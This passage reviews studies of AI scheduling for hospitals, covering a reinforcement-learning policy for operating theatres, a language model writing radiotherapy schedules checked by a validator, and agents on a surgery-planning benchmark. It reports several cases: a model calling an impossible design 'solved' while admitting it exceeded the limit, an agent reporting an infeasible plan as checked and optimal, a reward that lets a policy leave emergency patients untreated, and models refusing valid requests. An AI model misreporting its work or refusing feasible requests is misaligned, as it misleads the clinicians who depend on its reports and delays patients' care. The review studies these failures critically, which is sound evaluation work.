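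The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates how many points the rest of the day will bring. Suppose the estimate is 400 points. A theatre then starts a minor operation, which earns 8 points, and the estimate for the new state is 395. The choice was 8 + 395 − 400 = 3 points better than expected, so it becomes slightly more likely in similar states. Because the estimate covers the rest of the day, an action can also lose credit for problems it causes hours later. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so a few lucky days cannot change the policy much.

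All six theatres use the same network, so training applies what happened in one theatre to the other five. This is efficient but makes sense only if the theatres are alike.

### Rooms that choose in turn

When two theatres are free in the same slot, choosing for each separately could assign the same patient to both. A single controller choosing for all six theatres at once could prevent this, but with nine options per theatre it would have to choose among 9⁶ = 531,441 combinations. Liu and colleagues instead have the policy choose for one theatre at a time. Each choice removes that patient from the queue, and the inputs for later theatres include the earlier choices.

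This rules out assigning a patient twice. A busy theatre has only the "idle" action, so it can't start a second operation. Ordinary program code enforces both hard constraints, so they hold even if the network has learned badly.

Taking turns can still produce a worse combination than choosing jointly. For instance, the first theatre might take a patient who would have needed less set-up in the second. Liu and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equally good under certain conditions, one of which is that set-up times do not depend on the previous operation. Set-up times in their simulator do depend on it, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

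The more serious limitation is that the simulator does not include surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses, recovery beds or shared machines, and it allows any operation in any theatre. For example, a surgeon might have one patient at 9:00 in theatre 1 and another at 11:00 in theatre 2. If theatre 2 becomes free at 9:30, the policy may start the second patient there while the surgeon is still busy in theatre 1. The simulator would record no conflict and give the policy full credit, although the hospital could not carry out the plan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, but the results do not show how many of the policy's choices real staff could have followed.

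Action masking is one way to add such limits. A program removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tested this on three industrial problems, including paint shop scheduling. When many actions were forbidden, masking could be necessary for learning an effective policy, but a mask that enforced a poor rule of thumb could make results worse. In a hospital, the mask would need a live record of where each surgeon and machine is. *Exact Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Live Operating Room Reoptimization* (Müller, Moreno and Weiland, 2026) instead uses a solver for the same-day problem, which it models as a project whose tasks share limited resources. This form can include staff and equipment directly.

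### Results on 500 simulated days

Liu and colleagues tested the trained policy on 500 new days and gave every method the same arrivals. The table compares it with three of the six rules. One rule puts elective patients first and another puts non-elective patients first, both taking the longest operations first within each group. The third follows the original plan but starts an urgent or emergency patient's operation as soon as a theatre is free. The other three rules scored between 652 and 728 points over all days.

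| Method | Total reward | Elective operations, out of 55 | Urgent or emergency patients unserved | Overtime in all theatres, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All days** | | | | |
| Learned policy | 772.6 | 45.1 | 0.41 | 4.6 |
| Electives first | 758.6 | 54.5 | 4.07 | 7.7 |
| Non-electives first | 738.2 | 38.5 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Original plan | 669.3 | 37.1 | 0.15 | 3.2 |
| **Days with an emergency batch** | | | | |
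| Learned policy | 814.3 | 33.8 | 1.02 | 6.9 |
| Electives first | 837.8 | 54.4 | 7.51 | 13.4 |
| Non-electives first | 781.1 | 24.0 | 0.59 | 6.9 |
| Original plan | 776.9 | 31.3 | 0.43 | 6.0 |

The learned policy has the highest total reward over all days and completes eight more elective operations a day than the original plan. A safety reviewer would look first at the urgent and emergency patients left unserved. Over a year of 250 operating days, the policy would leave about 100 of them unserved, compared with 55 under the non-electives-first rule and 38 under the original plan. The gap between the policy and the non-electives-first rule is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

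An operation is "unserved" if it has not started by the end of the ten-hour day. A real hospital would presumably operate in the evening or transfer the patient, so the figure counts long and possibly dangerous waits rather than refusals of care. Some of these waits are unavoidable because, on a day with an emergency batch, the operations need about 780 slots of theatre time on average and the six theatres have 600.

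On emergency days, however, the policy left 0.59 more urgent or emergency patients unserved than the original plan did, while completing 2.5 more elective operations. That is roughly one more unserved patient for every four extra elective operations, a trade few hospitals would knowingly accept.

Liu and colleagues also rescale seven measures so that the best method scores 1 and the worst 0, then average them. The policy has the highest average, 0.81. But the electives-first rule leaves so many patients unserved that 0.41 and 0.15 unserved patients a day become similar scores, 0.93 and 1.00, so a reviewer should use the original units.

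The study's delay figure is not much help with emergencies either. The average delay under the learned policy is 17.9 slots, or 107 minutes, but this combines all patients and counts an elective operation that starts early as delayed. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that when patients share limited capacity, an evaluation must include waiting and how it is distributed among them. The study does not report how long emergency patients waited under this policy, either on average or in the worst cases.

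The researchers also compared the policy with an oracle, a solver that knows every arrival and duration in advance. On the one day for which they give figures, the oracle scheduled all 55 elective and seven non-elective patients and scored 872 points, while the policy scored 756. The 13% gap is respectable, because no real planner could match the oracle. But the oracle maximises the same reward as the policy, so a small gap shows only that the policy scores well on that reward.

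### How the reward weighs overtime, waiting and unserved patients

The policy's trade-offs follow from the weights in the reward. These are the values that Liu and colleagues list, applied to single events:

| Event | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| Emergency operation, started immediately | +50 |
| Minor elective operation, started on time | +8 |
| Emergency patient waits one hour before the operation | −0.5 |
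| Emergency patient waits four hours before the operation | −8 |
| One hour of overtime in one theatre | −0.05 |
| Urgent or emergency patient never has the operation | 0 |

Overtime has very little effect on the reward. The policy averaged about 46 overtime slots a day, which at 0.005 points per slot comes to 0.23 points out of 773, or 0.03%. The credit for one minor operation would offset 160 hours of overtime. The researchers describe the overtime term as accounting for staff workload and costs, but if they trained with the listed value, it had almost no influence on the policy. The policy's moderate overtime probably has another cause, such as its tendency to place long operations early in the day, and nothing in the reward would stop a retrained policy from losing that tendency.

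The weight on waiting is more worrying. The penalty for a four-hour wait by an emergency patient equals the reward for one minor elective operation. The policy also earns more points per slot from minor cases. An emergency operation takes 35 slots on average and earns at most 50 points. In that time, a theatre could do almost nine minor elective operations, with no set-up time between them, and earn up to 70 points.

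The formula omits patients who never have their operation, so the policy earns no credit for them but also incurs no penalty. It can even score higher by leaving some patients untreated. Once a minor urgent patient has waited 45 slots, or four and a half hours, starting the operation earns 8 − 0.004 × 45² = −0.1 points, while leaving the theatre idle earns zero. For an emergency patient, the score for starting the operation does not fall to zero until the end of the ten-hour day.

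The reward encourages this, though the policy may not have fully learned it. On the example days Liu and colleagues examined, the policy moved urgent and emergency patients forward. They report unserved urgent and emergency patients together, so it is unclear whether the policy mostly left minor urgent cases or emergencies. The electives-first rule is the clearest evidence that the reward is flawed. On emergency days, the rule left 7.51 patients unserved and caused 13.4 hours of overtime, yet it earned the highest score of any method. Better training would not correct this, because a policy that earned more reward could behave more like that rule.

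### How often emergencies happen

Liu and colleagues give two conflicting probabilities for an emergency batch. They describe the simulation as having a 5% chance of a batch in each slot, with at most one batch a day, but their list of settings gives a 40% chance per day. With 100 slots in a day, a 5% chance per slot would produce a batch on 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% of days.

The simulation probably used a 40% chance of an emergency, which fits the researchers' expected daily totals of about 65 patients and 677 slots of work. A 5% chance per slot would give about 68 patients and 780 slots. The researchers also report that 39.42% of the 500 test days had an emergency, but the averages in their results are consistent only with about 35%, or 174 days.

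A reviewer would want this settled because the ranking of the methods depends on it. Calculated from the separate results for days with and without a batch, the learned policy's average reward is higher than the electives-first rule's only if fewer than about 59% of days have a batch. If nearly every day had one, the policy would leave about 1.01 patients a day unserved, up from 0.41. A policy trained on such days might behave differently, which is another reason to know which days this one trained on.

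With a 5% chance per slot, half of all batches would arrive within the first hour and a half, when most of the day is still available for treating them. A hospital whose emergencies tend to come in the afternoon could not rely on results from such a simulator without first checking the simulated arrivals against its own records.

### Putting a cap on expected harm

The simplest repair is to subtract points for each patient left unserved, but somebody then has to decide how many. Among their plans for future work, Liu and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning, which lets a hospital set a limit on harm instead. Let *R* be a day's reward, *C* the number of urgent or emergency patients left unserved and *d* the highest acceptable average. The task is to

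maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*.

The Lagrangian method turns this into ordinary reinforcement learning by putting a price, λ, on each unserved patient. For a given price, training maximises

E[*R*] − λ × (E[*C*] − *d*).

After each round, the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (E[*C*] − *d*)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the cap is 0.2 patients a day, the price starts at zero and η is 50. If the policy leaves 0.41 patients unserved, the price rises by 50 × (0.41 − 0.2) = 10.5 points. It keeps rising while the policy exceeds the cap, and falls when the policy is below it.

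The published averages give a rough idea of how large the penalty for each unserved patient might have to be. The learned policy scores 34.4 points a day more than the non-electives-first rule but leaves 0.19 more patients unserved. The rule therefore scores better only if the penalty exceeds 34.4 / 0.19, or about 181 points. A developer might have chosen 50, to match the credit for an emergency operation, and the learned policy would still have scored higher. Retraining could find a policy that does better than either, so a smaller penalty may be enough. The method's advantage is that the hospital only has to choose the cap, which clinicians can discuss more easily than a number of points.

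In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out that updating the penalty weight automatically does not guarantee that the policy will respect the limit. On eight simulated robot tasks, they tested the update above and a version that also reacted directly to the size of the latest violation. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the first had an average cost of 9.1 but a return (total reward) of only 6.6. The second had a return of 22.3, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 25, both versions exceeded it. Neither was consistently better across tasks.

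Part of the difficulty is that the penalty weight reacts to violations accumulated over earlier rounds. It can keep rising after the policy has become safe enough, then fall too far, so violations swing above and below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces these swings with a technique from control engineering, though so far only in simulation.

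### Why an average does not protect a single day

Even a policy that meets the cap exactly can have very bad days, because the cap limits only the average. A cap of 0.2 unserved patients a day allows 100 over 500 days, which could mean one patient on each of 100 days or ten on each of ten days. On each of those ten days, ten urgent or emergency patients would still be waiting when the theatres were due to close.

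The learned policy's harm was already uneven across days. It left an average of 0.08 patients unserved on days without an emergency batch and 1.02 on days with one, so it would have met an average cap of half a patient a day without any change. On the emergency days, the standard deviation was 1.93, almost twice the average, which means at least five patients went unserved on at least one of those days.

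*Saute RL* (2022) shows the same pattern in a simulated driving task. One Lagrangian method averaged a safety cost of 16.7 per run, but the cost was at least 51 in 10% of runs and at least 64 in 1%. The paper's method adds the remaining safety allowance to the state, so the policy can become more cautious as the allowance runs out. Its average safety cost was 0.22, and its 99th percentile was zero. A hospital could give a scheduling policy a similar allowance for overtime. This would help less with unserved patients, because a batch of five emergencies can arrive when every theatre is busy.

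Hospitals could also cap a different quantity. A separate cap for emergency days would stop quiet days from offsetting bad ones. Liu and colleagues suggest limits on the longest non-elective waits, chance constraints on late finishes and a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst days, such as the worst 5%. Because this last limit applies to an average, one of those days can still be much worse than the rest.

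Hard constraints need a different mechanism. *Governance-aware autonomous retail coordination in artificial intelligence cities using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that a Lagrangian method controls a shop's overspending on average, whereas a purchasing budget is a limit in every period. Its system therefore blocks or corrects excessive orders before they go out. In a hospital, a mask could prevent any free theatre from starting an elective operation while an emergency patient is waiting. This would guarantee that emergency patients go before elective ones, but not that every patient gets a theatre. The non-electives-first rule already works in much the same way and still left 0.59 patients unserved on emergency days.

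A cap also applies only to the simulated days used in training. If the real hospital has emergencies more often, the average harm will exceed the cap even if the policy's behavior does not change. At the rates in the table, if the share of days with an emergency batch rose from 35% to 60%, the learned policy's unserved patients would increase from 0.41 to about 0.64 a day.

### Tests in surgery and nearby fields

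No test of a Lagrangian method for scheduling operating theatres appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent surgical studies use reinforcement learning in other ways. Ahmadian, Fakhrzad and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic operating room scheduling with emergency arrivals via deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to minimise total overtime, which barely counted in Liu and colleagues' reward. On invented data, the policy cut average overtime by more than half compared with a solver that replanned after each disruption, and produced schedules in under four seconds. Minimising overtime does not by itself limit how long an emergency patient waits. *e-Health Strategy for Surgical Prioritization* restricts its policy to groups of patients that fit the available capacity, which is a hard constraint on each choice. Fairness between patients is part of its reward, so the policy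 can trade it against efficiency.

*Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test in health care, a simulation of medical supply distribution in a district of Beijing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its constraints have an "if-then" form, such as requiring a minimum for region B if region A receives more than a certain amount. The penalty for breaking a constraint grows as violations continue, much like λ. The method satisfied the constraints better than earlier methods did. A hospital could use the same form to require that at least two theatres take no new elective patients if a batch of emergencies arrives. But the constraints apply to expected amounts, so they would not guarantee this on any particular day.

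A first test in surgery could use an existing algorithm. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed penalty weights for each task and plotted the return against the cost. Liu and colleagues' policy takes about two hours to train, so training 25 versions with different penalties for an unserved patient would take about two days on the same small computer. Clinicians could then see how many elective operations would be lost for each reduction in unserved patients, with emergency days shown separately, before they chose a cap.

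## A language model that schedules radiotherapy, checked by a separate program

A hospital has to change numbers in a reward and retrain to alter the priorities of a policy like the one Liu and colleagues trained. A language model can instead take priorities written as sentences. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 write complete schedules for a simulated clinic with three treatment machines. The model had no solver and could not run code. A validator then checked the schedules.

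### How radiotherapy compares with surgery

The machines are linear accelerators, which aim radiation at a tumour. Like operating theatres, they are scarce, treat one patient at a time and differ in which patients they suit. In the model clinic, which Zhang and colleagues based on their own clinic, only machine 1 can irradiate the whole body, and only machine 3 gives stereotactic treatment, a short course of precisely aimed radiation. A new course can begin only at three set times a day on each machine, because a physician must be available. Patients who need anaesthesia have restricted morning slots.

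These rules interact. Some patients have two sessions a day, at least six hours apart. If such a patient starts at 11:00, the second session cannot begin before 17:00, when the clinic closes, so only the earliest start slot on each machine avoids overtime. Many courses also run every weekday for five weeks, so one day's decision commits machine time for weeks afterwards.

Radiotherapy is much easier to schedule than surgery in one respect, because sessions take about as long as planned. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning‐based radiotherapy time prediction and treatment scheduling management*, predicted treatment time at one Chinese hospital to within a minute for 87% of test sessions and to within 90 seconds for all of them. Patient positioning time was slightly less predictable, with 81% within a minute. In surgery, *CPT to RVU conversion improves model performance* found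 that human schedulers came within 20% of the actual length in only 44.1% of operations. A radiotherapy schedule that is feasible on paper will usually be feasible on the day unless something breaks or somebody is absent. The same method could therefore work well for radiotherapy but produce operating lists that fail because of ordinary variation in the length of operations.

### The prompt and the validator

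Zhang and colleagues split the instructions into two prompts. A fixed prompt contained the clinic's rules, the objectives, the required format and what to do with an impossible request. A daily prompt added the current calendar, the new patients and any special priority. In one example, the model had to add six patients on day 8, leave days 1 to 7 unchanged and reschedule everything from day 8 until the last patient finished treatment. The model returned the whole schedule in one response, and nobody edited it before the check.

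The validator is an ordinary Python program. It checks:

- that every patient has been scheduled;
- the length of each session;
- the sequence of sessions in each course;
- that no two treatments overlap on the same machine;
- that each machine is suitable for its patients;
- the six-hour interval for patients treated twice a day;
- the start slots for new courses;
- the times of anaesthesia cases;
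- overtime.

Overtime is a soft constraint in this clinic. The researchers also reviewed randomly chosen schedules and patients by hand, and accepted a result only when neither they nor the program found a breach.

### What went wrong during development

The researchers refined the fixed prompt on about 40 simulated days that they did not use in the final test. Early schedules left out patients even though the machines had room for them. The prompt had not made clear that everyone needed a place, so the researchers told the model to schedule every patient if possible and to check that nobody was missing. The model also applied rules inconsistently when the prompt stated them only once, and repeating the critical rules in several places made it more reliable.

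Other early schedules were feasible but poor. They had unnecessary idle gaps, or one machine finished hours before the others. Some put a patient's second daily session late in the day, occasionally after closing time. A feasibility rate would not have revealed these problems, which the researchers found by looking at the schedules. They added an instruction for each one.

Repeating a rule in the prompt makes a breach less likely but doesn't rule it out, as a constraint in a solver would. The prompt may also fail with another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe informal trials in which Gemini 3 Pro often produced infeasible schedules from the same inputs, even after they refined the prompt. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to write scheduling code instead, which didn't produce acceptable schedules either. Yet in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival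 State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 general planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner, with a validation tool checking the solutions. A hospital therefore can't infer from a general planning test that a model will handle the hospital's rules, and it needs to repeat its own tests whenever the model changes.

### A simulated year

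The final test covered 260 treatment days and 1,400 new patients. The clinic treated about 90 patients a day, and their sessions filled 92% of the machines' opening hours on average, which was deliberately busier than normal.

Zhang and colleagues ran the year with three sets of priorities, and report that the schedules met the feasibility rules in all of them. The first set was to keep each patient's sessions at similar times within a week. Across the three runs, 98.6% to 98.8% of sessions stayed within the preferred one-hour window. The second added an instruction to keep patients on the same machine, which cut the rate of switching machines between consecutive sessions from 52.4% to 9.4%. The third let treatment times vary more when keeping them steady would leave a machine idle for over 20 minutes. In the earlier version of the paper, this reduced the average idle time on Fridays from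 170 to 89 minutes across the three machines, while switching rose by about two percentage points.

These runs are the best argument for using a language model, because a few sentences were enough to change the clinic's priorities as intended. They are weaker evidence of reliability. If each day's schedule independently has a probability *p* of being infeasible, the chance of a year without a failure is (1 − *p*)²⁶⁰. This chance is still 5% when *p* is about 1.1%, so one perfect year is compatible with a true rate of three infeasible schedules a year. Counting all three runs as 780 independent attempts lowers that rate to about one a year. But the runs used the same patients, and each day's calendar built on the previous one, so there were fewer than 780 independent attempts.

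A result for accepted schedules also differs from a result for first attempts, which a hospital needs in order to know how often staff will have to deal with a rejected plan. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) uses a stricter count, treating a missing or unreadable schedule as a failure and scoring every configuration out of 300 problems.

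The researchers used ChatGPT through its website, so they could not fix the random seed or set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. They recommend that future studies run each scheduling task several times with fixed settings and count the breaches.

### Comparison with solvers and with the clinic

Zhang and colleagues also scheduled the simulated patients with a simple heuristic and with CP-SAT, a widely used constraint solver, each under two sets of weights for the objectives. These schedules were also feasible, but their quality depended heavily on the weights, and improving one objective made another much worse. The language model's schedules were more balanced. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its prompt had been repeatedly refined to achieve this balance. A clinic that spent as long adjusting the solver's weights might get similar schedules,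 with the solver enforcing the limits.

The researchers then replayed six weeks of real work, with 2,043 appointments. The language model's schedules had 50.8% to 77.1% less idle time between treatments than the clinic's schedule, and treatment-time consistency rose from 86.7% to between 99.5% and 99.9%. None of the computer-made schedules needed overtime. This was an easier test of feasibility than the simulated year, because 2,043 appointments over 30 weekdays is only about 68 a day.

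The reduction in idle time is harder to interpret. Records seldom show why staff left a gap, and some of the gaps that the language model removed from the real schedule may have been useful. One of the two Dutch centres in *Radiotherapy treatment scheduling* (Vieira, Demirtas and colleagues, 2021) wanted five minutes free at the end of every hour to absorb delays. On three machines open for ten hours, that rule would reserve 150 minutes a day. The Johns Hopkins simulation's most compact schedules averaged 47 minutes of gaps. The simulation's average day had 1,655 minutes of treatment, slightly more than the 1,650 minutes the Dutch rule would leave.

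### Requests that cannot be met

A scheduler must also recognise when no acceptable schedule exists. Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of impossible request, each with several cases. Some were for new courses on a Friday, when none may start, or for a type of breast treatment to begin on a day other than the required Monday. Others included more new patients than the nine daily start slots could hold. The model identified the conflict every time and suggested alternatives, such as the next permitted day or a review by a person. It never silently broke a rule to produce a schedule.

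However, the fixed prompt listed these same situations as examples of impossible requests, with instructions to report them, propose solutions and ask for confirmation. The test therefore shows that the model can follow instructions for handling conflicts it has been warned about. These conflicts are also easy to find by looking up a weekday or counting patients.

Four new stereotactic patients on one day would be a harder case. They would fit within the nine start slots, but only machine 3 can treat them, and it has only three of those slots. If the simulation drew patients independently in the stated proportions, about eight days in the year should have had at least four new patients who could use only machine 3. The researchers report feasible schedules throughout, so either the generated patients happened to avoid this conflict or the start rule was looser than the paper describes.

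Evidence from engineering shows why the wording of such a test matters. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 recent models on designs for beams and spinning disks, some of which were loaded or spun beyond the point of failure. They did not tell the models in the main prompt that some designs were impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and no valid ones. The older Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it could calculate the limits accurately when asked for them separately.

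On a new set of 40 impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when asked for a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. In 10 of those 21 answers, it stated that the design exceeded the limit and still labelled the problem "solved". A hospital could likewise ask whether a day's requests are feasible before it asks for a schedule. It should also test the model on conflicts that the prompt does not describe, and the validator should ignore any claim in the output that the plan is valid.

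Refusing a possible request is also an error. In the same study, GPT-6-Luna wrongly rejected at least half of the valid disks when asked for full answers. In a clinic, that error could delay a cancer patient's treatment even though there was room in the schedule. Tests should therefore include difficult but possible days and score them separately from impossible ones. The two scores can diverge. As problems got harder in *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a planning benchmark in Bangla, one model's share of correct plans fell from 37.2% to 7.4%, while its detection of impossible requests rose from 54% to 67%.

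### Days when a machine breaks down

The simulation had no cancellations, breakdowns or emergency additions. But Youn, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Linear accelerator (linac) downtime analysis assisted with a Large Language Model (LLM)* that three machines at one institution were out of use for an average of 21, 47 and 67 hours a year, with a peak of 147 hours. They cite research suggesting that even one day's interruption to treatment may reduce control of some head and neck cancers by 1.4%.

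At the simulated clinic's average workload, losing one machine for a day would displace about 550 minutes of treatment. The other two machines would have fewer than 100 spare minutes between them, so about 25 patients would need overtime or another day. Stereotactic patients could not move to another machine. *A service evaluation of the clinical contingencies* reports that when urgent repairs closed a machine, staff could only delay new patients.

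Someone therefore has to decide whose treatment can wait, and the Johns Hopkins prompt gives little guidance on that. Researchers could easily test how well the model decides by removing a machine partway through a simulated day and having clinicians judge the model's choice of patients to postpone.

### What a validator can and cannot assure

If the validator is correct, every schedule it passes obeys the rules written into it, so the hospital does not need to know how the language model works to be sure those rules are met. But the hospital must be able to trust the validator, which should therefore be simple and separate from the scheduler. The verifier in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* shares no code with the solver or with the program that translates problems for it. It recalculates feasibility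 from the original problem and does not rely on the solver's feasibility result.

Asking a language model to review its own plan is a poor substitute for a separate checking program. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) added a critic (a second call to the same model) to agents built on four older models. With the critic, the agents recognised none of 40 impossible tasks, and 15% of their attempts at solvable tasks ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it. Newer models would probably do better, but a critic can still share the planner's mistakes. A checker that an agent writes for itself carries a similar risk.

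Like a solver, a validator misses any rule that nobody wrote down. Vieira and colleagues found many such rules when planners reviewed their solver's schedules. The first versions left out machine maintenance, staff breaks, the hours when specialised staff were present for certain patients, and one centre's limit of six new patients a day on each machine. The team adjusted the model over two years of meetings and messages, and left rare needs, such as a translator with limited hours, for planners to handle by hand. Even then, planners checked every requirement for only 20 of 213 patients at one centre and 10 of 51 at the other, because a full check took too long.

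The Johns Hopkins rules may have a similar gap, where the shared resource is an anaesthesia team instead of an X-ray machine. One type of anaesthesia patient must be treated at 8:00 on most days but can use any of the three treatment machines. The validator would allow two of these patients at 8:00 on different machines, even if the hospital had only one anaesthesia team available.

Written rules can also contradict each other. These anaesthesia patients' only session is also their first, and new patients cannot start before 9:00. A validator that applied both rules literally would reject every schedule with such a patient at 8:00. The anaesthesia rule presumably takes priority, but somebody has to decide that and write it into the program. A validator also cannot correct wrong inputs. If staff enter a patient in the wrong treatment category, it will check the schedule against the wrong requirements.

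### After a rejected plan

Zhang and colleagues rejected schedules that failed validation, but a clinic also needs a plan for replacing them before patients arrive the next morning. The simplest is to send the model a list of the breaches and ask for a new schedule. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing, two retries would reduce the failure rate to 0.1%. Failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because a confusing rule or an impossible request can make every attempt fail. Retries also don't fix faults that the validator cannot detect. The clinic should therefore set a small limit, such as two retries. Three attempts would take about 15 minutes, based on the roughly five minutes per schedule reported in the earlier version of the paper.

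After that, a solver can take over. The solver in the study by Vieira and colleagues needed five minutes to plan a week for two machines and almost an hour and a half for six, so a clinic can use it for the next day's schedule but perhaps not for a breakdown at 10:00. The solver can also prove that no plan satisfies the rules. The clinic must distinguish such a proof from a search that ran out of time, because a feasible plan may still exist after a timeout. This fallback requires somebody to keep the solver's constraints up to date, which removes some of the convenience of stating rules in sentences. The validator should check the solver's plan as well.

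If the solver finds no plan, or there is no time to run it, a person has to decide. The scheduler on duty should receive the last accepted calendar, a list of patients without a slot and the rules that prevent them from being booked. Keeping that calendar protects the slots of patients already in treatment while the scheduler looks for slots for the new ones. If a machine is out of use, its patients need new slots too. Some rules, such as closing time, may allow exceptions, while others, such as the six-hour interval, need a clinician's judgement. The language model can suggest an exception, but it should not be able to approve one or change the validator to allow it.

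## Language-model agents on a weekly surgery planning test

The language model that scheduled the Johns Hopkins radiotherapy clinic wrote its plans directly. A language model can also work as an agent, which reads files, writes and runs programs, and corrects them over many steps. A hospital could give such an agent the week's data and rules and let it build its own solver model. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 107 planning tasks from fields such as manufacturing, transport and health care. The paper was published in June 2026 and used models from early that year, so the agents it tested are now several releases old.

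### How the test works

For each task, the agent gets a written brief, several data files and an answer template. It has 45 minutes to write a mathematical model and a program that solves it. The program then has five minutes to produce a plan. The agent has no internet access and cannot see the validator.

The validator checks the plan's format and hard constraints, and a single breach means a score of zero. A feasible plan gets a quality score between 0 and 1. If the plan costs *O*, the researchers' reference plan costs *R*, and no plan can cost less than *B*, the score is

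*q* = ½ × (1 + (*R* − *O*)/(*R* − *B*)),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. A plan that matches the reference scores 0.5, and one that reaches the lower bound scores 1. An agent passes a task if its plan is feasible and scores above 0.4.

The standard for passing can be very strict. If the reference costs $100,000 and the bound is $98,000, a feasible plan that costs $100,400 fails. A hospital would probably accept a plan that costs 0.4% more than the reference, but not one that double-books a surgeon. The feasibility rate is therefore more informative about safety than the pass rate.

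### Thirty-six operations in twelve blocks

One of the hard tasks is to plan a hospital's elective surgery for the coming week. There are 36 operations and 12 blocks of theatre time. The agent schedules or postpones each operation, and gives each scheduled one a block, a place in the order and a start time. The main hard constraints are:

- The block must come after the day the patient is ready. It must also suit the specialty and any need for children's facilities, heart surgery or direct transfer to intensive care.
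- Each block has a limit on operations and on high-risk patients. It can include at most one patient who needs infection control, and that patient must go last.
- Start times must allow for set-up and turnover, and the block must end within a planned overtime allowance.
- Each type of anaesthesia has a daily limit.
- Surgeons must be qualified and available, have daily limits on operations and minutes, and cannot be in two theatres at once.
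- Shared equipment has a daily limit on uses. The number of operations using it at any moment, including the time to prepare it for the next patient, cannot exceed the number of units.

The cost of a plan includes opening blocks, postponing patients and operating on them late. It also includes overtime, idle time and overflow in the recovery areas, which the test calculates for 12 scenarios with different durations and emergency arrivals. A shortage of recovery, ward or intensive-care beds therefore seems to raise a plan's cost rather than make the plan infeasible.

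The rule against double-booking surgeons applies only to planned times, so a plan that passes may not be feasible on the day.

### Giving weight to the worst weeks

The surgery task adds a measure of tail risk to the cost because an average can hide very bad weeks. The measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost over the worst share of scenarios. When that share is not a whole number of scenarios, the last one counts in part.

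Suppose two surgery plans have these costs in 12 equally likely scenarios, in thousands of dollars:

| | Nine ordinary weeks | Three bad weeks | Average | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 each | 14, 20 and 26 | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan B | 12 each | 14, 15 and 16 | 12.75 | 15.25 |

The worst 20% of 12 scenarios is 2.4 scenarios, so the CVaR of plan A is (26 + 20 + 0.4 × 14)/2.4 = 21.5. Plan A is slightly cheaper on average, but its bad weeks are much worse. A planner has to decide how much weight to give each measure. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a bicycle-sharing task that weights the average at 0.4 and the CVaR at 0.6. With those weights, plan A scores 17.9 and plan B scores 14.25, so plan B is better.

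A solver cannot easily sort the scenarios from best to worst while it is still choosing the plan. It can use an equivalent formula instead, in which *L* is the cost and *t* a threshold that the solver chooses:

CVaR = the minimum over *t* of *t* + E[max(0, *L* − *t*)]/0.2.

For plan A the best threshold is 14. Two scenarios exceed it, by 12 and 6, so the average excess is 18/12 = 1.5, and 14 + 1.5/0.2 = 21.5.

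With only 12 scenarios, this CVaR depends on two or three invented weeks. A plan that handles those weeks well may still do badly in a kind of week the scenarios leave out.

### One robotic scope in two theatres

Li and colleagues describe two attempts at the surgery task in detail. The agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled 34 of the 36 operations. Its solver reported that the plan was optimal, and its own checks found no errors. But on day 3 the plan started two operations in different theatres at the same minute, and both needed the hospital's only robotic scope.

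The agent had included the scope in its model, which limited how often staff could use it each day and allowed time to prepare it between operations in the same block. Neither rule prevents two theatres from using the scope at once, so the solver had found the best solution to an easier problem.

An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also scheduled 34 operations, but its plan was feasible. The plan cost 110,194, compared with 111,966 for the reference plan, and scored 0.921. Even an older model could therefore produce a good plan within the limits.

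### When expert guidance made the plan worse

Li and colleagues also tested whether written advice helps. They gave an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nine guides by planning experts, on subjects such as routing and planning under uncertainty. On the surgery task, the agent's quality score fell from 0.843 without the guides to 0.357 with them, taking it from passing to failing.

The guides led the agent to optimise a simplified objective instead of the full cost, which was harder to solve. The new plan opened one block fewer, which reduced the costs known in advance. When the validator applied the full cost formula, the average cost across scenarios and the tail risk were both substantially higher. A real hospital using this plan would save the cost of one block but spend more in weeks when operations overran.

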